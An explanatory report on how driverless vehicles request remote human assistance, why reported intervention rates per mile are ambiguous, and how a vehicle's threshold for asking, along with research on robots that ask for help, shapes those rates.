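# Remote interventions per mile as a measure of autonomous vehicle capability and safety

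## How remote assistance for driverless vehicles works

Driverless taxis and trucks have no one on board who can take the wheel, but people still help them through what the industry calls remote assistance. When the software cannot interpret a scene with enough confidence, it can send a question over a mobile network to a person in an operations center, who looks at the camera images and sends back an answer. Operators track how often this happens, and dividing the number of events by the distance driven gives an intervention rate.

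The rate at which a driverless car requests human help may fall because its software has improved, because it is driving on easier roads, or because its developer has changed a setting so that it requests help less readily. Outsiders can rarely tell which, because the companies keep the rate secret. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that all seven US developers it questioned in 2026 had refused to disclose it.

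### The system and its limits

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver. In its proposed rules, California DMV (2025), the state's motor vehicle regulator, reserves the term for systems that can perform "the entire dynamic driving task on a sustained basis". The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving: watching the road, reacting to objects and events, planning maneuvers, steering, accelerating, braking and signaling. These terms come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts driving automation into Levels 0 to 5. At Level 3, the ADS does all the driving but may hand over to a person when something goes wrong. At Level 4, the level of today's robotaxis, the ADS must handle the failure itself within the conditions its developer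 designed it for.

Those conditions are the operational design domain: the roads, areas, speeds and weather in which the developer intends the ADS to drive. An operator can change the domain at short notice. In November 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, changed its domain to keep cars away from freeway closures after several had driven into closed lanes. When that failed to stop the incidents and California banned the cars from its freeways, Waymo suspended freeway service across the United States, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). A fleet that stops using freeways meets a different mix of problems, even if its software hasn't changed.

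When the ADS cannot or should not continue the trip, it brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state, for instance on the shoulder or at the curb. It does the same when remote help fails to arrive. Writing for the trucking company Aurora, Interiano (2026) told Senator Markey in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that a truck whose request goes unanswered would perform a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway. All seven companies sent such letters in February and March 2026. The letters contain many details about how remote assistance works, but these are the companies' own accounts.

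### A blocked lane, step by step

For example, a delivery van might be stopped in the lane ahead of a driverless car with its hazard lights on, and the car could only get past by crossing a lane divider.

The ADS first has to detect that it has a problem, and every later step depends on this because the remote agent answers only the questions the ADS sends. In *Smart Choices*, a description of its own service, the robotaxi developer Motional says a typical cause of a request is that the only open path would break a traffic rule the software follows. Often the ADS has worked out several ways forward but has no good basis for choosing among them. Philip Koopman, who works on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2025) that many robotaxi incidents happen because the vehicle failed to detect that it was time to ask. He regards reliable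 detection of unfamiliar situations as the first problem to solve.

Whether a car stops when it needs help depends on the company. Motional's cars come to a safe stop before requesting help. Waymo's automated driving system keeps driving and making decisions while it waits for a response, and it sends some requests even when it could confidently proceed, according to a letter to Senator Markey from Ryan McNamara, the company's head of operations.

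The request includes the context an agent needs. At Motional, this means views from the exterior sensors and cameras and a proposed plan, but agents cannot see or hear the cabin. At Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, the agent also sees which actions the ADS intends to take. Software then assigns the request to an agent. Waymo keeps its agents in a common pool and matches each request to one certified for that type of task. A task can be as simple as checking whether a passenger has left the car dirty. Tesla's agents watch a queue and cannot connect to a vehicle at will.

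The van may drive off before an agent replies, in which case the ADS no longer needs help. Waymo states in its letter that the ADS resolves "a vast majority" of requests before an agent replies, but it gives no percentage. A company could therefore count either all requests or only the sessions in which an agent answered.

If the van does not move, the agent approves the plan or suggests another. Motional's letter gives the example of two successive lane changes to get around a congested pickup area. In Motional's public account, an agent draws a path on the screen, which takes seconds. Waymo says the average time from request to advice is "a matter of seconds", including transmission and the agent's thinking time.

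The ADS then checks the advice against its current sensor data. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and ride services, lets its ADS reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. McNamara describes a Waymo car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road cleared, the car backed up to make space, the agent proposed merging again, and the car merged. If a Motional vehicle has no acceptable plan, it stays in its minimal risk condition, and the company may send a crew.

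### How many people do this

Waymo is the only large operator that has published a staffing figure. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in mid-February 2026. Roughly half of them were in the Philippines, according to the company's letter. The agents supported 3,000 vehicles, which each week together drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides. That works out to about 43 vehicles per agent on duty and about 340 miles driven per hour of an agent's shift.

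Neither number is an intervention rate. An agent might give a hundred short answers in the hour or none. The 70 also include the Event Response Team, senior US staff who handle collisions, police and towing.

The fleet has grown since. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reported about 4,000 vehicles and over 500,000 paid rides a week in September, and Waymo's November recall covered about 4,500 cars. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) used state regulator data to report 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week. Nearly half of Waymo's miles there carried no passenger, so interventions per ride and interventions per mile would measure rather different things.

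Waymo's February figure of 70 remote agents on duty at one time is still cited. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* repeated it alongside a fleet of over 3,800, but mistook it for the whole workforce. If Waymo still had 70 agents on duty in November, each would cover about 64 vehicles. If it instead hired agents in step with its fleet's growth, the ratio has not changed.

### Safety drivers, remote drivers and recovery crews

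A safety driver sits in the vehicle, watches the road continuously and can take the controls immediately. Companies use safety drivers mainly for testing. After Waymo suspended paid freeway rides in November 2026, it kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, according to Sega's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026).

Remote assistance leaves the driving to the automated driving system (ADS). According to BSI (2023), the British standards body, it does not include the dynamic driving task, the fallback when something fails, or "any immediate safety critical interventions". Similarly, under EU Regulation 2022/1426, quoted in guidance from DGITM (2024), a directorate of the French transport ministry, a remote intervention operator "shall not drive" the vehicle. Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox all told Senator Markey that their agents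 work within this limit. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, a summary of an industry consortium's guidance, notes that remote assistance saves fleet operators the cost and delay of sending someone to a stuck car.

In remote driving, a person at a distance controls the vehicle's motion, though definitions vary. The industry guidance defines it as performing the driving task or the fallback from afar. BSI's 2023 definition is wider and counts any one of steering, braking, releasing a brake or accelerating, as well as watching the road to make immediate, safety-critical interventions. Under this definition, somebody who only monitors a video feed, ready to press a stop button, would be a remote driver.

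Tesla permits remote driving as a last resort. Its agents can first give advice, change the route or move the car a short distance forward or back. If those options fail, an agent may take direct control, but only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less. The software then caps the speed at 10 mph. Tesla allows this so that a badly placed car can be moved out of the way without waiting for a first responder or a field crew.

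Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three crashes during such maneuvers: into a metal fence at 8 mph in July 2025, into a construction barricade at 9 mph in January 2026, and into a hidden tree stump at 2 mph in May 2026. Electrek observes that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, which is inevitable because crash reports exclude the takeovers that went well. Tesla does not publish how many of those there were. The three cases show that Tesla has used the capability on public roads and that a low speed limit does not prevent every collision.

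Waymo says it does not use remote driving, but one of its features comes close. If a car has stopped beside the shoulder of a high-speed road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move out of the lane at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used the feature outside training. It might well count as remote driving under the British definition.

When a problem can't be solved remotely, an on-site recovery crew drives out and moves the vehicle or has it towed. A rate that covers only remote events leaves out these recoveries, so it can fall while the number of stranded vehicles rises.

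### Why delay matters more to a remote driver

The pictures and commands take time to travel. Senator Markey's office collected figures showing one-way delays of 100 to 140 milliseconds at May Mobility, 200 at Nuro, 150 at Waymo's US centers, and 250 for Waymo's agents abroad. At Motional, information took 300 milliseconds to go from car to agent and 80 from agent to car. Some worst-case delays were longer, up to 500 milliseconds at May Mobility.

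At 30 mph a car travels about 4 feet in 100 milliseconds and 13 feet in 300. A remote driver sees the road as it was that long ago each time they adjust the steering, and each correction takes more time to reach the car. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At Tesla's cap of 10 mph, the car would travel a little over 4 feet in that time.

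When a car asks for advice about a blocked lane, the request and the reply each cross the network once. The exchange takes seconds anyway, and the ADS keeps braking and steering from its own sensors in the meantime. A few tenths of a second of added delay make little difference to whether the lane is still blocked. The agent's view of the scene can still become outdated, and the senator's office found no research or federal standard that sets a safe delay for assistance. Zoox says its car would not act on guidance that conflicts with what is really there. This helps the car avoid a pedestrian its sensors can see, but it offers less protection when the car asked for help because it could not make sense of what its sensors showed.

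### Whether advice is a form of driving

In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman rejects the line between assisting and driving. He judges an agent's role by whether the agent's decision can hurt somebody, regardless of whether the agent has a steering wheel. He points out that agents may have to interpret an unusual traffic signal or a police officer's hand gesture, decide whether a shape on the road is a person, or judge whether a car can safely move after a crash. He calls these life-and-death driving decisions. He sees a spectrum of roles, and for current systems he would call any assistance that involves vehicle motion "driving".

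He is partly worried about accountability. If the computer is formally the driver and the human agent only advises, a wrong answer from the agent can cause a crash for which no person is accountable. He would prefer to hold the manufacturer responsible whenever its system accepts bad advice. He thinks making the agent liable would be much worse, because the agent could be blamed for a failure of the system.

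The companies reply that the ADS keeps control throughout and decides whether and how to carry out a suggestion. Waymo adds that it does not use its requests to avoid collisions in real time. It also points to a 2025 audit in which the certification company TÜV SÜD confirmed that Waymo's practice fits the industry consortium's guidance on remote assistance. The audit is some evidence that Waymo's agents do not operate the controls, but it does little to answer Koopman, because he objects to the guidance itself.

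The companies' argument is stronger on control of the vehicle's motion, at least for systems that give agents no access to steering or brakes, but Koopman's is stronger on judgment. An agent who tells a car whether it may enter an intersection is making part of a safety decision, even if the car can still brake for a truck, and vehicles have followed wrong advice. However, agents also handle questions about things like a dirty back seat, and a simple count of requests gives those the same weight as questions about intersections.

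## What counts as a remote intervention

Senator Markey asked each company how often it used remote assistance, "for example, number of sessions per vehicle-mile or per trip", and what proportion of sessions altered the car's driving plan. A company could have answered with any of several rates, which could differ by a factor of ten or more for the same fleet in the same week.

The word "intervention" adds to the confusion because some engineers use it narrowly, while news reports use it for almost any help from a distance. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025), which classifies the jobs done in an operations center, defines a remote intervention as an action that directly influences the vehicle's movement, status or conspicuity. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) gives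 examples: releasing a car to start or continue its trip, ordering a safe stop, switching off the ADS, or sounding the horn. Neither advice nor steering counts. Under that definition, a company whose agents answered a thousand questions a day could truthfully report no interventions.

### The events

The widest count includes every request for help that the ADS sends, whether or not a person looks at it. A narrower count includes only answered sessions, which are requests that an agent replied to before the ADS had resolved the problem. Some replies only approve what the car had already proposed, so a company could narrow the count further to advice that changed the car's plan.

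Remote driving, which only Tesla among the seven companies permits, is a separate type of event. According to Tesla's letter, its agents can also lock the doors, reboot the vehicle's systems or change the destination. These commands are neither driving nor advice about traffic, so a company has to decide how to classify them.

On-site recoveries are not remote interventions, but counting them shows where remote help was not enough. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a paper on driverless cars that stop and get stuck, suggests that many such incidents needed first responders, either to contact remote assistance or to disable the self-driving system by hand. A company that counted only its own crews' visits would miss the cars that first responders handled.

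To see how far the counts can diverge, take an invented fleet that drives 12,000 miles in 1,000 hours and completes 2,400 trips.

| Event | Number | Miles per event | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent | 2,400 | 5 | How often does the ADS ask for help? |
| Answered sessions | 600 | 20 | How often does a person reply in time to matter? |
| Advice that changed the plan | 150 | 80 | How often does a person's choice replace the software's? |
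| Remote driving | 4 | 3,000 | How often does a person take direct control? |
| On-site recoveries | 3 | 4,000 | How often does somebody have to go to the car? |

Depending on what counts as a remote intervention, this fleet's rate could be one every 80 miles or one every 5 miles.

### Miles, hours, trips and minutes

Dividing the number of events by miles shows how far the system drives between events. Dividing by driving hours is more useful for staffing, because agents work by the hour. Events per mile multiplied by the average speed in miles per hour gives events per hour.

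The rate per mile can therefore change when a fleet changes roads, even if the rate per hour stays the same. A car that sends one request an hour sends one every 12 miles in city traffic at 12 mph and one every 60 miles on a freeway at 60 mph. Its rate per mile is one-fifth as high on the freeway, although the agents get as many requests per hour. An hour spent waiting at the curb with the ADS switched on adds to driving hours, if the company counts it, but not to miles.

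The rate per trip matters most to passengers, who may want to know how likely their ride is to involve an agent. The invented fleet has one answered session for every four trips, but fewer than a quarter of trips would have a session if some needed several. The share would be lower still if some sessions happened while the car was driving empty to a pickup. A company has to say whether it counts those sessions.

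The share of time under assistance measures how much agent time the fleet uses, which depends on the number and length of sessions. If each of the 600 answered sessions lasted one minute, the fleet would spend 10 of its 1,000 hours under assistance, or 1%. Twice as many sessions of half the length would also come to 1%, so this figure doesn't measure how often the cars needed help.

### The Cruise figures of November 2023

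The best-known real figures come from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, and came out during a crisis. In August 2023, a week after California allowed Cruise to charge the general public for rides, one of its cars collided with a fire truck. The state's DMV then restricted how many cars the company could run, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024). That October, a Cruise car ran over and dragged a pedestrian whom a human-driven car had already hit. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit, and the company paused its entire fleet.

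In early November the New York Times reported, citing two people familiar with the operation, that Cruise workers had intervened to assist the cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. Teslarati's *Cruise CEO explains robotaxi fleet’s human remote assistance system* quotes a reply that Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, posted on Hacker News. He said the Times had used the rate at which cars initiated remote assistance sessions. According to Vogt, the cars often did so before it was certain they would need help, and they resolved many of these sessions themselves before a human looked. Many others were requests for confirmation that took seconds, though some took longer and involved guiding the car through a difficult situation. He said Cruise's cars were under remote assistance for 2–4% of their time in driverless mode, which he considered low enough that reducing it much further would save little money.

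Cruise told CNBC that a remote assistance session typically occurred every four to five miles and that it typically had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*.

Four to five miles lies inside the range the Times had printed, so this correction was smaller than it might seem. Vogt's stronger objection was that a session opened by a car was not the same as an intervention by a worker. But Cruise's spokesperson also said that the cars often opened these sessions before it was clear they needed help, so the company's own figure probably counted requests too. The dispute depended on how often a worker answered, and neither Vogt nor the spokesperson gave that number.

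The staffing figures also differ, probably because the Times counted the whole operations staff and Cruise counted only its remote assistants. The Times had reported 1.5 operations workers per vehicle, which is 22 to 30 times Cruise's ratio.

Cruise's distance and time figures imply an average session length if one assumes a speed, which Cruise did not give. At 12 mph, a car takes 22.5 minutes to drive 4.5 miles. If it is under assistance for 3% of that time, the session lasts about 40 seconds. The ends of Cruise's ranges give 24 seconds (4 miles and 2%) and one minute (5 miles and 4%). At 20 mph, the middle estimate falls to about 24 seconds.

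Sessions could average 40 seconds even if many were quick confirmations, but the others would have to be fairly long. If half took 5 seconds, the other half would have to average about 75. Alternatively, Cruise may have included time when cars were waiting for an agent or resolving the problem themselves. The company did not say what it timed. If all of that time did occupy an agent, an agent covering 15 to 20 cars, each in session 3% of the time, would have been busy for 45–60% of a shift, so the figures are at least compatible with one another.

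The choice of speed changes the session length by less than a factor of two, but the choice of which event to count can matter far more. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019), a mathematical study of staffing for remote operations, used Cruise's reported 5,204.9 miles per disengagement to estimate how often cars would need a remote operator. A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual driving during testing. Cruise later reported a rate of remote sessions more than a thousand times as high.

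The share of driving time was also higher than in September 2022, when GM Authority's *Remote human supervision may be required for autonomous vehicles* (2022) put it at less than 1%. By November 2023 it was 2–4%. The cars may have requested help more often or needed longer sessions, perhaps because they were driving in harder places, or Cruise may have changed what it counted. The percentages alone aren't enough to tell how much each of these contributed.

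Vogt resigned later that month. Fortune (2023) reported that Cruise had lost $1.9 billion in the first nine months of the year. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business and began merging Cruise's technical work into its own driver-assistance program. Cruise's remote-assistance figures describe a fleet that no longer exists, so they don't show how often Waymo's or Tesla's cars request remote assistance today.

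### Requests that end without an answer

Waymo made a similar point to Vogt's in a 2026 letter. It called the raw number of requests "not material to understanding the performance of the ADS", partly because the ADS resolves "a vast majority" of them before an agent replies.

Waymo is right that a count of requests overstates how often people help, but by how much depends on the share of requests the ADS resolves by itself. Agents answer one in five requests if the ADS resolves 80%, but one in a hundred if it resolves 99%. "A vast majority" could describe either share, so the number of requests agents answer could differ by a factor of 20.

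The percentage also depends on how fast the agents are. Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane and drives away after 15 seconds. If the agent replies after 10 seconds, the session counts as answered. If the agent needs 20 seconds, the ADS resolves the request on its own, so slower agents make the same car look more self-sufficient.

Waymo presents a falling rate as a sign of progress, saying that improvements to the ADS have "materially reduced the rate of RA requests per mile", and then dismisses the raw count as uninformative. Both claims could be true, because a falling rate can indicate progress even when its level is hard to interpret. But that requires Waymo to have counted requests the same way throughout, and nobody outside the company can check whether it did.

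Waymo says it tracks how often its cars request remote help, by city, time of day, and projected trips and mileage, so that it can schedule enough staff. It withheld that frequency as a trade secret, along with the proportion of sessions that changed the car's plan. Waymo objects to counting raw requests because they include those the ADS resolved alone, but this is no reason to withhold the proportion, which excludes them.

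### Hard cases

A count also needs rules for events that do not fit neatly, and each rule can change the rate.

One of the easier cases is a remote agent's check on whether a passenger has left the car dirty. It should count toward a measure of workload because it takes the agent's time, but not toward a measure of driving ability, because it reveals nothing about driving. Shi and colleagues similarly limit their study to tasks that concern control of the vehicle's motion. Tesla's agents also speak to riders who ask for help, and those calls would count as workload for the same reason.

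It is harder to classify events in which the agent confirms the car's plan. A count of changed plans leaves them out. However, a Motional car has already stopped when it requests help, and it may stay stopped unless the agent approves a plan. May Mobility's agents approve choices that may take the vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behavior. In cases like these, the car needed a human decision even though the decision matched its proposal. By contrast, a Waymo car that requests extra context while confident that it can proceed would probably have driven on anyway. A company could separate the two kinds of confirmation by recording whether the car was waiting for the answer.

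Sometimes one obstacle leads to several exchanges. In Waymo's example of the cyclist, the agent gave advice twice about the same problem. An operator might reasonably count all requests made within five minutes at the same place as a single event. If it later extended the limit to ten minutes, its intervention rate would fall even if its cars performed the same. A single van can also block five cars from the same fleet, which gives the agents five requests to handle but shows only one situation the software could not handle.

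A request times out when no agent replies, the ADS finds no solution, and the car pulls over and waits. Time-outs don't count as answered sessions. If a company cut its staff so far that many requests timed out, its answered sessions per mile would fall, which would look like an improvement even though more of its cars were stopped at the roadside. Time-outs need a separate count because a general category of requests that ended without an answer would also include those the ADS resolved by itself.

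The ADS can also reject an agent's advice. The session counts as answered because the agent replied, but the plan doesn't change and the car may still be stuck. A company that reported only the sessions that changed the plan would leave out some of its most difficult cases.

### The argument from missing standards

May Mobility gives the lack of common definitions as a reason not to publish its numbers. It wrote in its letter that without standardization the companies' numbers "aren't comparable and could be misleading".

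Companies count remote sessions differently. Cruise counted sessions that its cars initiated, while May Mobility refers to the rate at which its remote team initiates them. At Aurora, according to Interiano, a session begins recording when a specialist opens the assistance software. If a car asked for help but solved the problem before anyone opened the software, Cruise's method would count one session and Aurora's would record none.

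Formal definitions do not settle what counts as a remote intervention. The SAE definition, which Shi and colleagues quote, limits remote assistance to cases where the ADS "encounters a situation it cannot manage". Taken literally, this leaves out the requests that Waymo's cars send when they could confidently proceed. *When Stopping Fails* describes remote assistance as guidance to a vehicle that enters a minimal risk condition, which would leave out requests from a car that is still driving normally. Shi and colleagues also cite a 2023 literature review, which found that the same term can refer to different tasks and that one task can have several names.

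Companies that define remote interventions differently could still publish their figures, along with their definitions, so that readers could see which comparisons were valid. Each company's figures would be comparable with its own earlier ones as long as its definition stayed the same. May Mobility also argues that competitors could use its internal metrics to harm it. That is consistent with the claim that the numbers are not comparable only if a rival's engineers could interpret them better than the public could.

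In *Could Cruise be the Theranos of AI?*, the AI critic Gary Marcus started from much the same uncertainty and drew the opposite conclusion. He was skeptical, but accepted that Cruise might be very cautious and that its interventions might be minor. He argued that people needed to know what the remote staff were doing, and why, before passing judgment. His argument is stronger here, because May Mobility's worry about misleading numbers is a reason to explain them.

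Shi and colleagues propose separating remote assistance from remote driving according to how the vehicle's own system processes the person's input. If companies shared these definitions, they could classify the help they give, but they would still have to decide whether two requests about one vehicle are one event or two, and whether to count a request that times out.

Publishing the mix of requests without the total does not show how the overall rate has changed. Motional told the senator that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026, a drop it credited to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance. The overall rate per mile would have fallen by almost 90% if all other interactions had stayed equally frequent, but it would not have fallen at all if they had become about nine times as frequent.

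## How the vehicle's threshold for asking sets the rate

A company can change its intervention rate by changing when its cars ask for help, even if it counts events the same way and the cars drive no better or worse. The software asks for help when its estimate of risk or uncertainty exceeds a threshold, so raising the threshold makes the car ask less often. None of the seven developers gave Senator Markey its threshold, and Waymo's letter lists "specific system boundaries" as confidential. The public information on how to set such a threshold comes from decision theory and from experiments on other kinds of robots.

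### When asking is worth the cost

Statisticians treat the question of when to ask for help as classification with an option to abstain. For example, a machine that reads handwritten postcodes can either name a digit or pass the envelope to a clerk. C. K. Chow, who studied character recognition in the 1950s and 1960s, worked out the best policy, now called Chow's rejection rule. The machine should abstain whenever its chance of error exceeds a fixed level, which depends on how bad abstaining is compared with making a mistake.

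In the simplest version the clerk is always right. Remote agents are not, so the rule for a car needs one more term. Let p be the chance that the car's own plan is wrong, q the chance that the car does the wrong thing after an agent has answered, c the cost of asking, and L the loss from an error. The cost of asking includes the agent's time and the delay to passengers and traffic. If the car goes ahead alone, its expected loss is pL. If it asks, it pays c for certain and still faces an expected loss of qL. Asking is therefore better when

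pL > c + qL, or, dividing by L, **p > q + c/L**.

Suppose agents are wrong 0.2% of the time, an average error costs $1,000 and a request costs $1. The threshold is 0.2% plus $1/$1,000, or 0.3%. If a request costs $5 because the agents are busy and the waiting car blocks traffic, the threshold rises to 0.7%. The car should then ask less often, even though its driving hasn't changed.

As the loss from an error grows, c/L shrinks towards zero and the threshold falls towards q. It never falls below q, so the car should not follow an agent's advice in situations it handles better than the agent does, even where a mistake could kill somebody. The threshold should also vary with the situation, because creeping around a parked van and entering an intersection with broken signals involve very different losses.

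The rule is an idealization. It gives the car only two options, but a real car can also wait or pull over, each of which has its own drawbacks and risks. A developer may also never calculate p, and may instead write fixed triggers, such as asking whenever the only open path crosses a lane divider. A fixed trigger still implies a threshold, but nobody has to work out its value.

### Three policies for the same car

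An invented example shows how much the threshold matters. Over 1,000,000 miles, a car meets 100,000 scenes in which it could ask for help. Its own plan is wrong in 0.01% of the 90,000 easy scenes, 0.5% of the 9,000 medium scenes, and 5% of the 1,000 hard scenes. Agents are wrong 0.2% of the time in every kind of scene, and the car follows their advice.

| The car asks in | Requests | Miles per request | Errors in easy scenes | Errors in medium scenes | Errors in hard scenes | All errors |
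|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard scenes only | 1,000 | 1,000 | 9 | 45 | 2 | 56 |
| Medium and hard scenes | 10,000 | 100 | 9 | 18 | 2 | 29 |
| All scenes | 100,000 | 10 | 180 | 18 | 2 | 200 |

The same car's request rate varies by a factor of 100 across the policies. The policy with the lowest rate causes almost twice as many errors as the middle one because it leaves the car to handle medium scenes alone, where agents would do better. Asking in every scene causes the most errors because agents are 20 times as likely as the car to be wrong in easy scenes, which raises the errors there from 9 to 180. A car that never asked would make 104 errors in total.

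If a request costs $1 and an error costs $1,000, the three policies cost $57,000, $39,000 and $300,000. The middle policy is cheapest, as the 0.3% threshold implies. If a request costs $5, asking only in hard scenes is cheaper than the middle policy, at $61,000 compared with $79,000. An operator that switched from the middle policy to asking only in hard scenes would then save money and cut its request rate by 90%, but its cars would make 27 more errors.

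Real agents probably make more mistakes in hard scenes than in easy ones. If they were wrong in 2% of hard scenes, each policy would cause 18 more errors and the ranking of the policies would stay the same. If they were wrong in more than 5%, the car would do better never to ask in hard scenes.

### Why the risk estimate must be calibrated

The rule only works if the car's estimate of p is roughly calibrated. For example, the car's plan should be wrong in about one in a hundred of the scenes that the software rates at 1%. This is hard to check on the road because once a remote agent has changed the plan, nobody sees what the car would have done by itself. The developer has to replay the scene in simulation or have somebody judge the original plan.

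Suppose the software in the invented example underestimates its risk tenfold. It rates hard scenes at 0.5% and medium ones at 0.05%, so with a threshold of 0.3% it requests help only in the hard ones. Its request rate falls by 90% and its errors rise from 29 to 56, with the threshold unchanged. If the software instead overestimates its risk fortyfold, it rates easy scenes at 0.4%, requests help in every scene and makes 200 errors.

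A developer who notices a uniform bias like this can correct it by moving the threshold. The missed requests that worry Koopman are harder to prevent. They happen when the software mistakes particular hard scenes for easy ones. If it did so in 200 of the 1,000 hard scenes, no threshold would catch them unless the car also asked in every easy scene. Under the middle policy, requests would fall by only 2%, but errors would rise by a third, from 29 to about 39.

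*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) describes a way to correct for poor calibration. Its system, KnowNo, uses a language model to plan a robot's actions. If someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, the model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model then assigns each option a probability, which may be poorly calibrated.

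To correct this, the researchers collected 400 example situations, labeled the right answer in each, and recorded the model's confidence in that answer. For a target success rate of 85%, they set a cutoff that the right answer would clear in at least 85% of the examples, with a small margin because 400 is a limited sample. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option above the cutoff. If exactly one is left, it acts. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

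With conformal prediction, the user picks a success rate, and the method guarantees it even if the model's probabilities are poor. The rate of requests for help follows from that choice.

In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly known preferences. With a target success rate of 75%, KnowNo completed 74% of the tasks over 50 trials and asked for help at 58% of the steps. Without any help, the robot completed 38%. A comparison method used the language model's probabilities without correcting them, and with the same nominal error setting it asked at 87% of the steps. When the researchers loosened that setting until the two methods planned equally well, it still asked at 72%. Both methods used the same robot and language model, so the difference came from how each turned confidence into requests. Poor calibration produced too many requests here, but it could produce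 too few in the invented car.

The team also tested different language models on a kitchen task, again with a fixed target success rate. Google's PaLM-2L asked for help in 67% of cases and OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 in 86%, while both planned correctly 87% of the time. The researchers did not run GPT-3.5 on the physical robot. The weaker model needed more help to reach the same success rate, so a request rate can reflect ability, but only if somebody first sets the standard of performance and checks that the system meets it.

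Three things would make this harder for cars. The guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly, which sets q at zero. It also assumes that new situations come from the same mix as the calibration examples, and a fleet that enters a new city breaks that assumption. Finally, driving requires far lower error rates than sorting toy food. The method needs at least 499 labeled examples for an error rate of 0.2%, and almost a million for one error in a million. With fewer, it can't set a cutoff, so the robot would always ask.

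### Algorithms with a help budget

An operator can also decide how much help to give and let the software find the threshold. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm that lets the user set the share of time steps at which a robot may call for a person. If the user chooses 1%, the algorithm sets one threshold that only the riskiest 1% of all the states the robot has visited exceed, and another that only the most unfamiliar 1% exceed.

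The algorithm hands control to a person if either risk or unfamiliarity is too high, which is closer to remote driving than to remote assistance. Risk is one minus the estimated chance that the robot will reach its goal. To measure unfamiliarity, the algorithm trains several versions of the robot's control software on different samples of the data and checks how much their outputs disagree. The robot regains control only when its risk has dropped below the median and its chosen action is close to the person's. This condition is stricter than the one for handing control over, which stops control from switching back and forth.

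The researchers tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to thread a ring over a peg. With a user-set budget of 1%, unfamiliarity triggered a switch at 1.15% of time steps and risk at 0.79%. They regard both as roughly within budget, although the two add up to almost twice that budget. After training, the robot succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts by itself and in all 20 attempts with help available.

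A budget works even with uncalibrated risk scores, as long as they rank risky states above safe ones, because the algorithm selects the top 1% regardless of the scores' values. But a budget controls only how often the robot asks and does not limit its error rate. In the invented example, with a budget of 1% of scenes, the robot asks only in hard ones and makes 56 errors, while with a budget of 10% it makes 29.

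A fixed budget would also hide progress. If an operator recalculated the threshold after every software update, a much improved car would still request help in 1% of scenes. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the budget could be lower at night, when fewer people are available. The request rate would then depend on the time of day, even for the same robot doing the same task.

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to many robots that share a few helpers. The software gives every robot a priority score and sends each free person to the robot with the highest score. A person can help only one robot at a time, so the number of people limits how many robots can get help at once. In the main test, 100 simulated robots shared 10 algorithmic supervisors, so at most a tenth of the fleet could receive help at any moment. A robot might therefore get no help on a busy shift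 in a situation where it would have received help on a quiet one.

The best ranking generally gave human help first to stuck robots, then to uncertain ones, then to those at risk of getting stuck. With it, robots achieved up to 8.8 times as much per unit of human time as with the alternatives. Its advantage was small in a test with four real robot arms and two people. The researchers suggest that this was partly because people choose arbitrarily between equally good moves, so a robot that learns from them is uncertain even where it needs no help. A car that can safely pass a traffic cone on either side could likewise be very unsure which side to choose, yet have almost no chance of making a mistake. If it asked for help whenever this kind of uncertainty crossed a threshold, it would make requests that prevent no mistakes.

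### An experiment with a walking robot

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when only the rule for asking changes. Twenty people each supervised a four-legged Spot robot for three ten-minute sessions, in random order, as it explored an outdoor area. In one session the robot sent no alerts, in another it followed fixed thresholds, and in the third it used a rule that software had learned from 134 simulated missions. The participants also had to check the robot's labels for objects it had detected, so they could not watch it all the time. When they thought the robot needed help, they placed a waypoint on a map for it to follow.

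The fixed rule sent an alert if the robot had moved less than 4 centimeters in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new in 10 seconds. The learned rule used the robot's recent progress, the obstacles around it and the results of past interventions. During training, the software learned to predict how well the robot would do alone and how much a person would help. These predictions correspond roughly to p and q in the rule for asking. The learned rule sent most of its alerts when the robot was unlikely to make progress alone, and among those cases it favored those where help was likely to work.

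| | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
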